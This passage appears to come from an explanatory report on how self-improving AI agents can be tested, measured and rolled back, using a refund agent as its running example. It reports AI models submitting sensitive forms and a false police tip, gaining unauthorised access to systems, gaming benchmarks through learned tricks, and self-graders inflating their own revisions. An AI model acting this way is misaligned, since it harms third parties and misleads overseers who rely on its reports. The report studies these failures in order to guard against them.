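An undo program that works today may fail later, when the harness is in a different state. EvoUndo therefore tests it in many artificial states, for example one in which a tool with the same name already exists. In the main experiment, the program had to succeed in all 10 states used for feedback to the model, at least 19 of 20 similar hidden states, and at least 19 of 20 hidden states with unfamiliar features. This test is demanding, but an undo program that fails in one state out of twenty would still pass it about a third of the time.

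Sah and colleagues asked an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to write changes for 600 tasks. Of the results, 478 did what the task required, but 197 of those (41%) failed the undo test. The failures depended heavily on the kind of change:

| Kind of change | Useful changes | Failed the undo test |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 0 |
| Event listeners (code that runs when something happens) | 100 | 9 |
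| Tools | 85 | 47 |
| Files and other resources | 61 | 35 |
| Several parts at once | 60 | 31 |
| Middleware (steps that every request passes through) | 76 | 75 |

The model then had up to four attempts to repair each failed undo program, but it repaired none of them with any of the four kinds of feedback. This was mainly because EvoUndo's original undo commands covered only settings, prompts, tools and the routing of requests. No command could restore the old order of middleware, for example. Once Sah and colleagues added commands for the missing parts, the model repaired 180 of the 197 programs, which meant that 461 of the 478 useful changes (96%) could be undone. The designer of a harness therefore largely determines which changes an agent can undo.

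Stricter testing again involved a trade-off. On 300 new tasks, raising the number of feedback states from 2 to 20 reduced the share of wrongly approved undo programs from 16.8% to zero, but it also reduced the share of successful repairs from 49.7% to 35.0%.

They also compared EvoUndo with saving a copy of the old state. Each method had to undo one change without damaging a second, legitimate change made after it.

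| Method | Success when the second change was in a different part | Success when it was in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved state | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only what the first change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring the whole state was bound to fail here, because it always deletes the second change. Saving only the affected parts worked better than EvoUndo, and EvoUndo was never the only method to succeed. Sah and colleagues suggest that EvoUndo may help where such a copy is unavailable or insufficient, but they haven't shown this. Saving the affected parts before each change therefore seems best for most agents. Testing the restoration in advance is worthwhile with either method. Neither works well when the same part is changed repeatedly, which is likely if an agent revises the same group of settings or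 tools every week.

### Effects outside the system

EvoUndo covers only the agent's own harness, so it can't restore data held by an outside service or take back a message. An engineering post on tianpan.co (2026) distinguishes actions that can be reversed, actions that can only be compensated for, and actions that are final. For example, a company can compensate for a wrong charge with a refund, and it can cancel a meeting, though every guest will receive a notice. An email is final once someone has read it. The post recommends labeling every tool with the kind of action it performs.

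A delay can make some final actions reversible. If the shop usually detects a bad version within two days, it could hold large payments for two days and cancel those that a bad version had approved. Honest customers would wait longer for their money. Data can similarly be archived before it is permanently deleted. Replies in a live conversation are harder to delay.

Such measures help only if somebody notices the problem in time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In some cases, Claude submitted sensitive forms it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact. The models had not modified themselves, so these cases are not failures of self-improvement, but they raise the same problem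 of undoing what an agent has done.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The model had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They found that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to officers. Going back to an older Claude model would not have withdrawn the form, so any protection came from the website.

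Detection can take even longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed a set of relevant ones. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

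With delays like these, the "limited time" in the rollback promise can be months. If the refund agent made one wrong payment in every 1,000 tasks, it would make about 810 in 81 days, and most would probably be too old to reverse. Limiting what an agent can do is then more useful than keeping old versions of it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, a restriction that applies whichever version of the model is running.

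## How prompts, memory and tools change the problem

The acceptance tests, loss budgets and rollbacks described so far assume that each version of the agent stays fixed, so that people can run it, measure it and run it again later. This assumption holds well when the agent edits its prompt but poorly when it adds to its memory. It holds for new tools the agent writes only if people can test them without affecting the outside world.

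### Prompt edits fit acceptance tests best

Updating a prompt replaces one text with another. The shop can save both texts and run them on the same tasks as often as it likes, and the old one doesn't change. A paired test such as PACE therefore needs no modification.

Methods that learn from past records are less suited to prompt edits. SPIBB assumes that a policy can change in one situation and stay the same in all others. But the model reads the whole prompt on every task, so a new rule about lost parcels may also change how the agent handles damaged items. The shop can prevent this by using the new prompt only for types of task where tests have shown it does no worse than the old one, and keeping the old prompt for the rest. If it wants a single prompt for everything, it has to test all important types of task, including those the edit isn't meant to affect.

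Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, describe an agent, RSEA, that can always return to its unadapted form. It starts as a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, with no added text. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Run the agent with its current text on a set of practice tasks.
2. Let the model rewrite the text, which holds a strategy, some skills and some procedures, in the light of its successes and failures.
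3. Score the new text on separate validation tasks.
4. Continue the search from the new text if it scores at least as high as the current one.
5. Record it as the best version only if it scores strictly higher than every earlier best, including the empty text.

If no text ever beats the empty one, RSEA returns the plain agent. The table compares the two on new tasks:

| Benchmark | Test tasks | Plain agent | RSEA |
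|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | 134, run five times | 64.6% | 69.3% |
| GAIA (questions that need web searches) | 30 | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| τ-bench (customer service for a shop) | 60 | 41.7% | 40.0% |
| WebShop (online shopping, scored from 0 to 1) | 100 | 0.429 | 0.437 |

Only the ALFWorld difference is statistically significant. On WebShop, every candidate scored lower than the plain agent in validation, so RSEA returned the empty text. Both WebShop scores therefore come from the same agent, and the difference between them is due to chance. The improvement on ALFWorld was uneven. Success at examining objects rose from 6.7% to 26.7%, but success at cleaning them fell from 80.0% to 73.5%.

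*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit on newly broken tasks. Its agent keeps a small library of skills, which here are short written instructions added to the prompt. After each batch of 48 tasks, a model writes up to four candidate edits, each adding, changing or removing one skill. The system tries every candidate on up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had failed and half solved. It also reruns the current library, because results vary from run to run.

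Let $F$ be the number of earlier failures that a library now solves, and $R$ the number of earlier successes that it now fails. With the subscript 0 for the incumbent and $c$ for the candidate, the system accepts the candidate only if

$$(F_c - F_0) - (R_c - R_0) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad R_c \le R_0.$$

Suppose the incumbent solves 2 of the earlier failures on the rerun and fails 3 of the earlier successes. A candidate that solves 12 and fails 4 has a net gain of 9 over the incumbent, but it violates the second condition because it fails more of the earlier successes than the incumbent does. A candidate that solves 6 and fails 3 has a net gain of 4 and passes. The second condition compares totals, so a candidate may fail a task that the incumbent solves if it solves another that the incumbent fails.

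The main experiment used MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in a simulated system of health records, with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Moll and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| No skills | 40.6% |
| One edit per batch, adopted without a test | 40.1% |
| Four edits per batch, adopted without a test | 63.5% |
| Test run on every candidate, but edit chosen at random | 67.2% |
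| Acceptance test without the limit on broken tasks | 81.8% |
| Full method | 88.8% |

When the agent wrote one skill at a time and adopted it unchecked, it did no better than with no skills. Four unchecked edits per batch did help, but the acceptance test added about 25 points to that. The version that chose at random used as much computing as the full method, so extra computing doesn't explain the gain. However, the test is the main reason training took about 3.7 times as many model calls as the simplest methods that store notes without testing them.

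The third study, *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026), uses a language model to control a simulated robot arm and changes only the rules and facts in the model's prompt. An automatic check rejects rules that contain numbers or task names, which makes it harder to fit the rules to particular scenes. Facts may contain numbers, but each number must appear in a measurement that the fact cites. A candidate prompt replaces the current one if it solves at least 3 more of the 72 validation episodes without increasing the number of unsafe episodes.

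Yang and Xu then tested the prompts on 33 tasks of kinds absent from training, with three attempts at each. The starting prompt solved 42 of these 99 episodes, and the prompts from five improvement runs solved 60 to 84. A simpler agent that kept every new set of lessons without testing it solved only 24 after four rounds. By then, its lessons included references to training tasks and instructions to use heights taken from particular scenes.

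The successful prompts worked mainly by getting the model to do more in each call. An episode allowed only 14 calls, and the starting prompt failed whenever it ran out of them. The new rules put a whole movement, from picking up an object to setting it down, into a single call. With 20 calls allowed, the advantage shrank to between 15 and 21 episodes for the three prompts tested. One of the learned prompts also made a different model worse, reducing its successes from 21 to 13. The result of an acceptance test therefore applies to a prompt and a model together, and the test needs to be repeated if the model is replaced.

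Yang and Xu also let the system rewrite the instructions by which it writes new rules. One rewrite passed its test. In three fresh runs, using the prompts this rewrite produced, the system solved 229 of 297 episodes on one set of unseen tasks, compared with 166 under the original instructions. But results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. The arm also touched the table in two episodes on the unseen tasks, which never happened under the original instructions. This violated a safety criterion set in advance, so Yang and Xu do not claim verified and safe recursive improvement.

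### No significant loss is not yet a guarantee

Nguyen and colleagues report that RSEA was never significantly worse than the plain agent, but their test on customer-service tasks could easily have missed a loss. RSEA solved 24 of the 60 tasks, and the plain agent solved 25. If their results differed on a fifth of the tasks, the 95% confidence interval for RSEA's change in success rate would run from a loss of 13 percentage points to a gain of 10.

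RSEA's selection rule can also choose a version that is worse than the plain agent. Suppose it tries four candidates that are all exactly as good as the plain agent and measures each of the five versions once. Barring ties, each is equally likely to score highest, so a candidate replaces the plain agent four times out of five. Candidates slightly worse than the plain agent would replace it only a little less often. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that with few validation tasks, the rule keeps the validation score from falling but may not do the same for every new test.

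In the robot study, a candidate with no effect passes validation about 28% of the time. If a run tries four such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 73%. Yang and Xu chose this lenient rule because they rely on the unseen tasks to judge whether the agent improved.

GRASP fell below its starting point in some tests. On new types of task in a second medical benchmark, the agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 83.6% without skills, while GRASP averaged 67.0%, with large differences between runs. Skills learned on MedAgentBench also lowered success from 51.5% to 47.2% on a benchmark whose tools work differently. Moll and colleagues also added their acceptance test to five other methods. With one candidate at a time, all five improved on familiar types of task, but none clearly improved on new types.

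Separate test tasks don't help if they share a flaw with the tasks used in the search. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found such a flaw in a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions. In 21 of the 35 questions used to improve the harness, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. This option was right every time, and all three improvement methods learned to choose it. On held-out questions, one small model then correctly answered all 53 that had this kind of option, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't. A harness that had learned this trick would have passed an acceptance test on the same kind of question.

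A proved guarantee needs more than a good record on benchmarks. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, state one set of sufficient conditions. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent fixes at most $K$ candidates. Only then does somebody draw $m$ fresh, independent tasks and run the incumbent and every candidate on all of them. The system may accept a candidate whose measured lead exceeds

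$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(KT/\delta)}{m}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every accepted candidate is then truly better on that mix of tasks. For 20 rounds of four candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, a lead of 10 points is enough with about 1,500 fresh tasks per round. With 36 tasks, the size of GRASP's test, a candidate would need a lead of 64 points. GRASP also draws its test tasks from earlier work, with equal numbers of failures and successes, so they don't represent the usual mix. Its results are good evidence that it helps to test skills on these benchmarks, but they don't provide this guarantee.

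### Memory never holds still for a test

An agent with memory changes during ordinary work. If $m_t$ is its memory before task $t$, the next memory is

$$m_{t+1} = U(m_t,\, x_t,\, y_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the task, $y_t$ is what happened, and $U$ is the agent's way of taking notes. Suppose the refund agent writes a note after each conversation. A test of 200 conversations then measures 200 slightly different agents, and the shop puts the 201st into service. Nobody has tested that one. The conversations also influence one another through the notes, so they are not independent.

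Testing every note separately isn't practical, because a shop with 1,000 conversations a day would use up an error budget almost at once. Under the scheme of Wu, Yin and colleagues, the 1,000th test has an allowed error probability of about 0.000005%. To pass, a new note would have to win 25 decisive tasks in a row, but most notes concern only a few tasks.

Notes also affect one another. If the agent retrieves the eight most relevant notes for each task, even a correct new note can do harm by pushing out an old one that was needed.

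Wrong entries in an agent's memory tend to last. In an experiment described in *MemDoctor* (2026), 80% of the wrong values that researchers planted were still there at the end of the dialogue. These values raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points overall, by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence for the answer, and by 10 points when it did. Keeping the original records alongside the agent's summaries therefore seems to offer considerable protection.

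One error can also produce others. In an experiment from *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a model kept a running account over eight steps and compressed its notes after each one. A single wrong subtotal planted at the start made about seven of the eight later steps wrong, and a correction at the end recovered little. Without that error, no step went wrong. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a stored error, like the refund agent's wrong note about customers abroad, can pass into new notes.

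Some agents with such memories ended up worse than if they had never adapted. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Agentic Context Engineering*. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that has a model rewrite a single set of notes after every task. After 60 tasks, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of the agent without notes. Zhang and colleagues call this sudden loss of detail *context collapse*.

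Dynamic Cheatsheet also had the worst result in the RSEA study, scoring 0.136 on WebShop. The table lists this and other declines. None of these methods tested an update before adopting it.

| What the agent kept | Tasks | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten notes (Dynamic Cheatsheet) | AppWorld (everyday apps) | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| Rewritten notes (Dynamic Cheatsheet) | WebShop | 0.429 | 0.136 |
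| Correction notes after each batch | MedAgentBench, with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47.7% | 37.8% |
| Skills from successful runs (SkillX) | new task types in the second medical benchmark, same model | 83.6% | 28.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the WebShop collapse to the missing acceptance test. A test would probably have caught such a large drop, but its absence doesn't fully explain the collapse. Another method without a test, which stores concrete workflows from successful runs, scored 0.460 on WebShop, higher than both RSEA and the plain agent. On ALFWorld, RSEA without separate validation tasks solved 66.7% of new tasks, almost the same as the 67.3% it solved with them. Untested memory seems to risk occasional large losses more than a steady decline.

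### Freezing the memory and merging later

The shop can create a testable version of the refund agent by freezing its memory. The agent reads only an approved snapshot and writes new notes to a separate waiting area. Once a week, say, the shop tests the snapshot against a copy that includes the new notes, then merges the notes or discards them. Both copies stay unchanged during the test, and the memory is reset after each task. Merging the notes weekly turns thousands of small changes into one candidate a week, so the shop can again use an ordinary acceptance test.

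The drawback is that the agent can't use a lesson until the next merge. The agent needs some information sooner, such as a customer's new address. The shop can keep such facts in a database that both versions read and delay only the general lessons. A wrong address then affects both versions, so the comparison remains fair, but no acceptance test will detect the error.

Storing memory as separate items also helps. Zhang and colleagues' method, ACE, gives every note an identifier and counts how often it helped or misled the agent. The model proposes additions and corrections to individual notes, and ordinary code merges them. No single step can then wipe out the whole memory, and the shop can see what changed. This prevents context collapse, but the agent can still do worse than its baseline. In the RSEA study, an agent using ACE solved 40.0% of the customer-service tasks, while the plain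 agent solved 41.7%.

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, tested delayed merging for skills, which their agent extracts from its own work and stores as text. They distinguish three kinds of *skill contamination*: a single skill can be harmful, two skills that are harmless alone can contain conflicting advice, and the whole collection can start to lower performance as such cases accumulate. The agent can also copy a mistake from one skill into the next, because it reads its existing skills when it writes new ones.

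In their system, a new skill starts in a *cold* store that the agent cannot read. It moves to a *warm* store if it has the right format, does not lower the success rate on 14 separate tasks, and passes a language model's review for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. To avoid testing every combination of warm skills, the system builds the *hot* set, the only one the agent reads, by adding them one at a time and keeping each only if it raises the measured performance of the whole set.

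The table shows success on 50 command-line tasks over five rounds. The agent with three handwritten skills and no learning solved 46%.

| Round | Every skill adopted | Number of skills | Tested skills only | Number of skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

The agent that adopted every skill lost most of its gain but never fell below its starting point. Removing eight harmful skills afterwards recovered only two points, which supports testing skills before adopting them. Without the joint selection step, the agent that tested its skills ended with 58 of them and scored 64%, so some skills that passed their individual tests seem to have been harmful when combined with others.

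These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the agent learned its skills from the same 50 tasks. On 200 simpler tasks from another benchmark, the agent solved 57.5% with the handwritten skills, 65.5% with all the learned ones and 69.0% with only the tested ones. The last two results differ by seven tasks. The test of each individual skill is also weak, because a skill that breaks one task in twenty has about an even chance of breaking none of the 14 test tasks. Shang and colleagues argue that the rise in one column and the fall in the other could not be chance, but that claim is too strong given only 50 tasks and wide, overlapping confidence intervals.

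*RIZZ* (2026) delays merging in a different way. The agent keeps separate notes for each kind of task, and a lesson moves into the general notes only if evidence from several kinds of task supports it. For the refund agent, a rule learned from lost parcels would at first apply only to lost parcels. This limits the harm from a bad lesson, though a useful general rule takes longer to spread.

### Tools add actions that the old records don't cover

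A skill that consists of instructions works like a prompt edit, but a new tool or a skill that contains a program can give the agent an action it never had. The baseline never took that action, so neither importance weighting nor SPIBB can estimate from the baseline's records whether the action helps.

Only a trial can supply the missing data, but acceptance tests assume that failed trials are harmless. They can run a bad candidate hundreds of times because failures in a sandbox only use computing time. If the refund agent writes a tool that sends money, a test against the real payment service could pay hundreds of people by mistake. The shop therefore needs a simulated service that accepts payment requests without sending money, but the test can miss faults that the simulation doesn't reproduce. For example, a tool that pays twice when the real service responds slowly would pass if the simulated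 one always responds immediately.

In a related problem, the robot arm touched the table in seven episodes on unseen tasks, always under an improved prompt. The same part of the gripper made contact each time. That part sits 12 millimetres below the tip, but the agent's tools report only the tip's position. In six of the episodes, the agent had moved the tip to exactly 12 millimetres above the table. The arm never touched the table under the starting prompt, partly because the agent ran out of calls more often and so grasped fewer objects.

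The agent couldn't have learned the right clearance, since no tool measured it and its prompt could contain only measured facts. Yang and Xu conclude that the software that moves the arm should refuse such commands. Like a cap on refunds in the shop's payment service, this limit holds for every version of the agent because the agent cannot edit it. Shao and colleagues found that a tool that is harmless in the task it was written for can be dangerous in another, so such limits matter more as agents write more tools.

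Replacing an existing tool is easier to test than adding one, because the shop can give both versions the same inputs. But Wei and colleagues point out that a changed output can cause failures in other parts of the agent, so testing the tool alone isn't enough.

The benefit of a tool may also appear only after several tasks. Wei and colleagues describe an agent that wrote its own tools for a series of similar spreadsheets. After the first task it had used 4,895 more tokens than an agent without the new tools, but after five tasks it had saved 110,351. A test on single tasks, with a reset after each one, would have rejected this useful change. For such tools, each test case should be a whole series of tasks, so a test of the same statistical strength requires running several times as many tasks.

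An agent that may edit any of its own code could also change the code that tests it. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) prevents this by keeping the outermost program and the evaluation data out of the agent's reach. The agent can rewrite its harness and even the procedure that rewrites it, and it saves every version it adopts with its score. In four text-based games, the best harnesses raised progress by 15 to 39 percentage points. They brought no improvement in NetHack, a much harder game. Zhou attributes this to the limits of the model.

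### What the unchanged agent can do with the same budget

An evolved harness may score higher only because it uses more computation on each task. For example, it may sample five answers from the model and take the most common one, which the unchanged agent could also do.

Ding and colleagues measure this by giving the old harness as much computing per task as the new one. They also switch off any tricks in the new harness that exploit quirks of the benchmark. The total gain then splits into three parts:

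$$\text{gain} = \text{effect of the tricks} + \text{effect of extra computing} + \text{remainder}.$$

In one test of creativity, the new harness gained 6.9 points over the old one, but the old one gained 5.1 points from extra computing alone. Across 21 cases with a significant gain, tricks accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. At most the remaining third was real improvement, because some tricks may have gone unnoticed. In five of the 21 cases, the new harness did worse than the old one on held-out tasks. In two of those five, the method had detected no tricks and no effect of extra computing, so the whole gain had counted as possible improvement.

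The most extreme trick appeared in ALFWorld, where a harness for a very small model grew to 503 lines of code and stopped calling the model. The harness looked up where each object usually is and followed fixed procedures. It solved every task used in the search and nearly all held-out tasks. Ding and colleagues suspect that the stronger model that wrote the code already contained knowledge of the benchmark. The program could fail completely in a household with unfamiliar objects.

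Wang and colleagues, whose experiments included GPT-5.4's loss of five tasks after revising its harness without test results, also compared harness evolution with simply trying again. Each method had a budget of five attempts or rounds on 89 command-line tasks. The table gives the average success rate over three models:

| Method | With test results | Without test results |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 67.6% | 68.2% |
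| Original harness, best of five attempts | 82.0% | 72.3% |
| Evolved harness, one attempt | 69.7% | 67.4% |

With test results, the second method could keep any attempt that passed. Few real tasks come with such a test, and the refund agent can't learn which of five replies is right before it sends one. But repeated attempts still did better than evolution when the model had no test results and had to pick the attempt it thought was best. An evolved harness should have one lasting advantage, since the shop pays for the search once but pays for repeated attempts on every task. That advantage is worth little if the improvement doesn't carry over to new tasks. When Wang and colleagues evolved the harness on 45 tasks, chose a version with 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34, the average success rate was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

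The RSEA study found a similar pattern on ALFWorld. Adding retries with written reflections raised the plain agent's success rate from 64.6% to 76.4%, which was higher than the evolved text achieved without retries. Combining the two gave the best result, 79.4%.

A gain from extra computing doesn't violate the guarantee, since the new version does solve more tasks than the baseline. But the shop could have got the same gain by allowing more attempts, which is easier to undo and adds no untested instructions. Before adopting an evolved harness, it is therefore worth comparing it with the baseline using the same amount of computing for both.

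Harness evolution improved scores in long, unfamiliar games with detailed feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, Wang and colleagues allowed 2,000 actions per game. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite its memory, skills and tools, and GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. On five other games, the gains were 13% or 8.5%, depending on the model. These figures use the best score reached at any point in a run, so we can't tell from them how often a later change made the agent worse.

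## What feedback the guarantees need

Statistical guarantees account for bad luck in which tasks come up and how the agent answers them, but not for misleading feedback. To rely on the guarantees, the shop needs scores that track its real goal, test tasks like those the agent gets in use, a stable environment, outcomes that arrive before the decision, and records that include every reason for past actions. If one of these is missing, more data usually doesn't help and may make a wrong decision more likely.

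### A grader biased towards the new version

Suppose a language model grades the refund agent's work. The old version truly solves 70% of its tasks. The grader passes 95% of good outcomes and 5% of bad ones, so the measured success rate is

$$0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.05 = 68.0\%.$$

A new version truly solves only 68%, but it writes more persuasively, and the grader now passes 15% of its bad outcomes:

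$$0.68 \times 0.95 + 0.32 \times 0.15 = 69.4\%.$$

The agent has become two points worse, but its score has risen by 1.4 points. Testing on more tasks makes this wrong result look more certain. With 1,000 tasks per version, a standard test at the 5% significance level has a 17% chance of accepting the worse version. With 10,000 tasks the chance is 69%, and with 100,000 it is nearly 100%.

Errors that affect both versions equally do much less harm. If the grader still passed 5% of bad outcomes, the new version would score 66.2%, and the shop would see a fall of 1.8 points. If a grader passes a share $s$ of good outcomes and a share $f$ of bad ones for both versions, the measured difference is $(s-f)$ times the true one. A poor grader with $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.3$ would halve the difference, so the shop would need about four times as many tasks to detect it, but the better version would still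 tend to score higher. By contrast, a grader that is even slightly more lenient with the new version can hide a small loss. In the example, the new version looks at least as good as the old one once the grader passes about 10.6% of its bad outcomes.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence that such biases arise when systems improve themselves. In one case, a model's code reviews became more favourable while the code got worse. In another, a model that wrote tasks and a model that solved them increasingly agreed on wrong answers. Graders can also become more lenient, so a later version gets a higher score for the same work. Human feedback has similar problems. For example, users approved of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. If the grader changes, the shop can rescore the old version with the new grader, but the new grader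 may have its own biases.

### When a model judges its own revisions

The bias may be hardest to notice when an agent grades itself. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six language models rewrite their own system prompts. Each model wrote drafts, tested them in conversations it designed, and chose which to keep and when to stop. One GPT-4o run went through 101 versions without stopping. GPT-4o described its fiftieth version as a "remarkable evolution", although it had mostly replaced adjectives and section titles.

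Stroganov then checked a sample of the changes that models had made when told to create better versions of themselves. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions twice, once under the older prompt and once under the newer one. A judge compared the answers without knowing which was which, then compared them again in the opposite order. If the two verdicts disagreed, Stroganov counted the answers as indistinguishable.

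| Model | Comparisons | Newer version better | Older version better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The judge found no improvement in any of GPT-4o's changes. For GPT-5.1, it often preferred the older version, whose answers were shorter and more focused. That result is less certain, because if the two versions were equally good, the older one would still win at least eight of 11 decided comparisons about 11% of the time. Most of the Claude models' wins came from the first prompt they wrote. Of their six later changes, two were better, two were worse and two were indistinguishable.

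The judge was the same model under its older prompt, so it may have shared the blind spots of the model that made the change. It was also given only one answer per version. Still, this check was stricter than any the models had applied themselves. In 631 notes and explanations, they never mentioned that a difference between two versions might be due to chance. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may check more carefully.

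Running code is usually a better check than asking a model for its opinion. In one part of Sengupta's coding agent, about half of the proposed edits failed because the text they were meant to replace didn't match the file. A plausible cause was that the model had copied the plus and minus signs that mark changed lines, so the system tried removing them from 34 failed edits. None of them worked afterwards, and the system rejected this repair.

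The agent also writes its own tests from the description of a bug. It keeps a test only if the unrepaired program fails it. The benchmark's hidden tests measure only the finished repair. The agent's tests may still miss part of the bug, and Pu and colleagues cite evidence that self-written tests can reward behaviour that fails in deployment. They describe a method that searches for small test suites that can detect changes in a program's behaviour. On one coding agent, these suites rejected 59.9% of the revisions that changed its behaviour, while the project's existing tests rejected 25.3%.

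### A few trusted labels and many cheap ones

Conversations have no tests that a computer can run, and paying people to check every one is expensive. The shop can instead let a model grade a large number of tasks and have people check a small random sample of them. The sample shows how far the model's grades are off on average, and the shop corrects the large result by that amount:

$$\text{estimated success} = \text{average model grade} + \text{average of (trusted grade} - \text{model grade)}.$$

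The first average covers all the tasks, and the second covers only the checked ones. Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference*. In the example, the correction is +2.0 points for the old version and −1.4 points for the new one, which gives the true rates of 70% and 68%.

The shop needs fewer trusted grades than if it used them alone, because the model grades most tasks correctly and the correction therefore varies less than success itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point fall with a 5% test, the shop would need trusted grades for about 2,000 tasks per version instead of 6,600, assuming the model grades so many tasks that chance variation in its average is negligible. That is still a lot of trusted grading for an agent that edits itself every night.

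The shop has to check each version separately. If it applied the old version's correction to the new one, it would estimate 71.4% and still adopt the worse version. The checked tasks must also be a random sample. Checking only the conversations that customers complain about will miss persuasive wrong answers that nobody questions. And the trusted grades must be more accurate, which is doubtful if fluent replies also persuade the checkers.

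### Tasks that resemble the real work

Even with a perfect grader, test results can mislead the shop if the test tasks aren't typical of the agent's work. MOSS, for example, builds its trials from conversations that went badly. Suppose such conversations make up 10% of the refund agent's work, and a new version raises success on them from 10% to 30% but lowers success on the other 90% from 77% to 73%. The test shows a gain of 20 points, but overall success falls from 70.3% to 68.7%.

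A random sample of recent real tasks avoids this. If the shop must choose tasks another way, it can measure success for each type of task and weight the results by how common each type is. Weighting assumes that the test tasks are typical of their type, and it can't correct for a type that the test leaves out. A random sample can still miss rare problems, and tasks written by a model may cover them even less well. According to Pu and colleagues, when generated examples replace real ones round after round, rare patterns disappear first.

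An agent can also learn bad habits from unusual test tasks. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which some tasks used self-signed certificates, which don't pass the usual check that a website is genuine. A self-improving system added a permanent instruction to skip this check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further improvement on clean tasks. The instruction had helped on the test tasks, so measuring success on them more precisely would not have prevented this.

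### Outcomes that arrive late

Some mistakes take longer to discover than others. Suppose that when the refund agent wrongly refuses a claim, customers report it within two days, but when it wrongly pays one, the mistake is found only in the monthly audit.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 8% | 3% |
| Wrongly paid | 2% | 9% |
| Failures visible after two days | 8% | 3% |
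| Failures visible after the audit | 10% | 12% |

After two days the new version seems five points better but is actually two points worse. Paired evaluation doesn't prevent this, because the more generous version makes the kind of mistakes that take longer to appear. The shop could wait for the audit before deciding, but an agent that edits itself every night would have written about 30 more versions by then. It would have to edit itself less often or keep untested edits out of use for a month.

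Early signals can speed up the search for improvements. The final result in Sengupta's coding tasks is only "solved" or "not solved", which doesn't show whether a model that never fully solves a task is getting closer. Sengupta therefore gives partial scores for steps such as producing a patch that applies to the program, and credits each attempt with the best score it reached, even if it later spoiled a good repair. This is reasonable when the agent is looking for ideas, but Sengupta's acceptance test uses the same measure, so it could accept a version that often spoils its own work. The equivalent for the refund agent would be full credit for a correct decision that it later reversed.

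### Causes missing from the records

Methods that learn from records assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the action and its outcome. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses hormone replacement therapy as an example of this assumption failing. In an observational study, women who took hormones had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease. In the parallel clinical trial, researchers stopped the hormone treatment early because heart disease had become dangerously common. The women in the observational study who took hormones differed from the others in ways the data didn't fully capture, and such differences are called *hidden confounders*.

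The same thing can happen with refunds. Suppose the shop always pays refunds and wants to know whether vouchers would work better. It has records from human staff, who offered each customer one or the other. Half the customers were calm and half were angry, but nobody recorded their mood. Staff gave vouchers to 90% of calm customers and 10% of angry ones.

| | Vouchers succeed | Refunds succeed |
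|---|---|---|
| With calm customers | 80% | 90% |
| With angry customers | 40% | 70% |
| In the records | 76% | 72% |
| If every customer got one | 60% | 80% |

Refunds work better for both groups, but vouchers look better in the records because they mostly went to calm customers. If the shop switched to vouchers, its success rate would fall by 20 points. SPIBB wouldn't prevent the switch, since the records contain plenty of examples of both actions.

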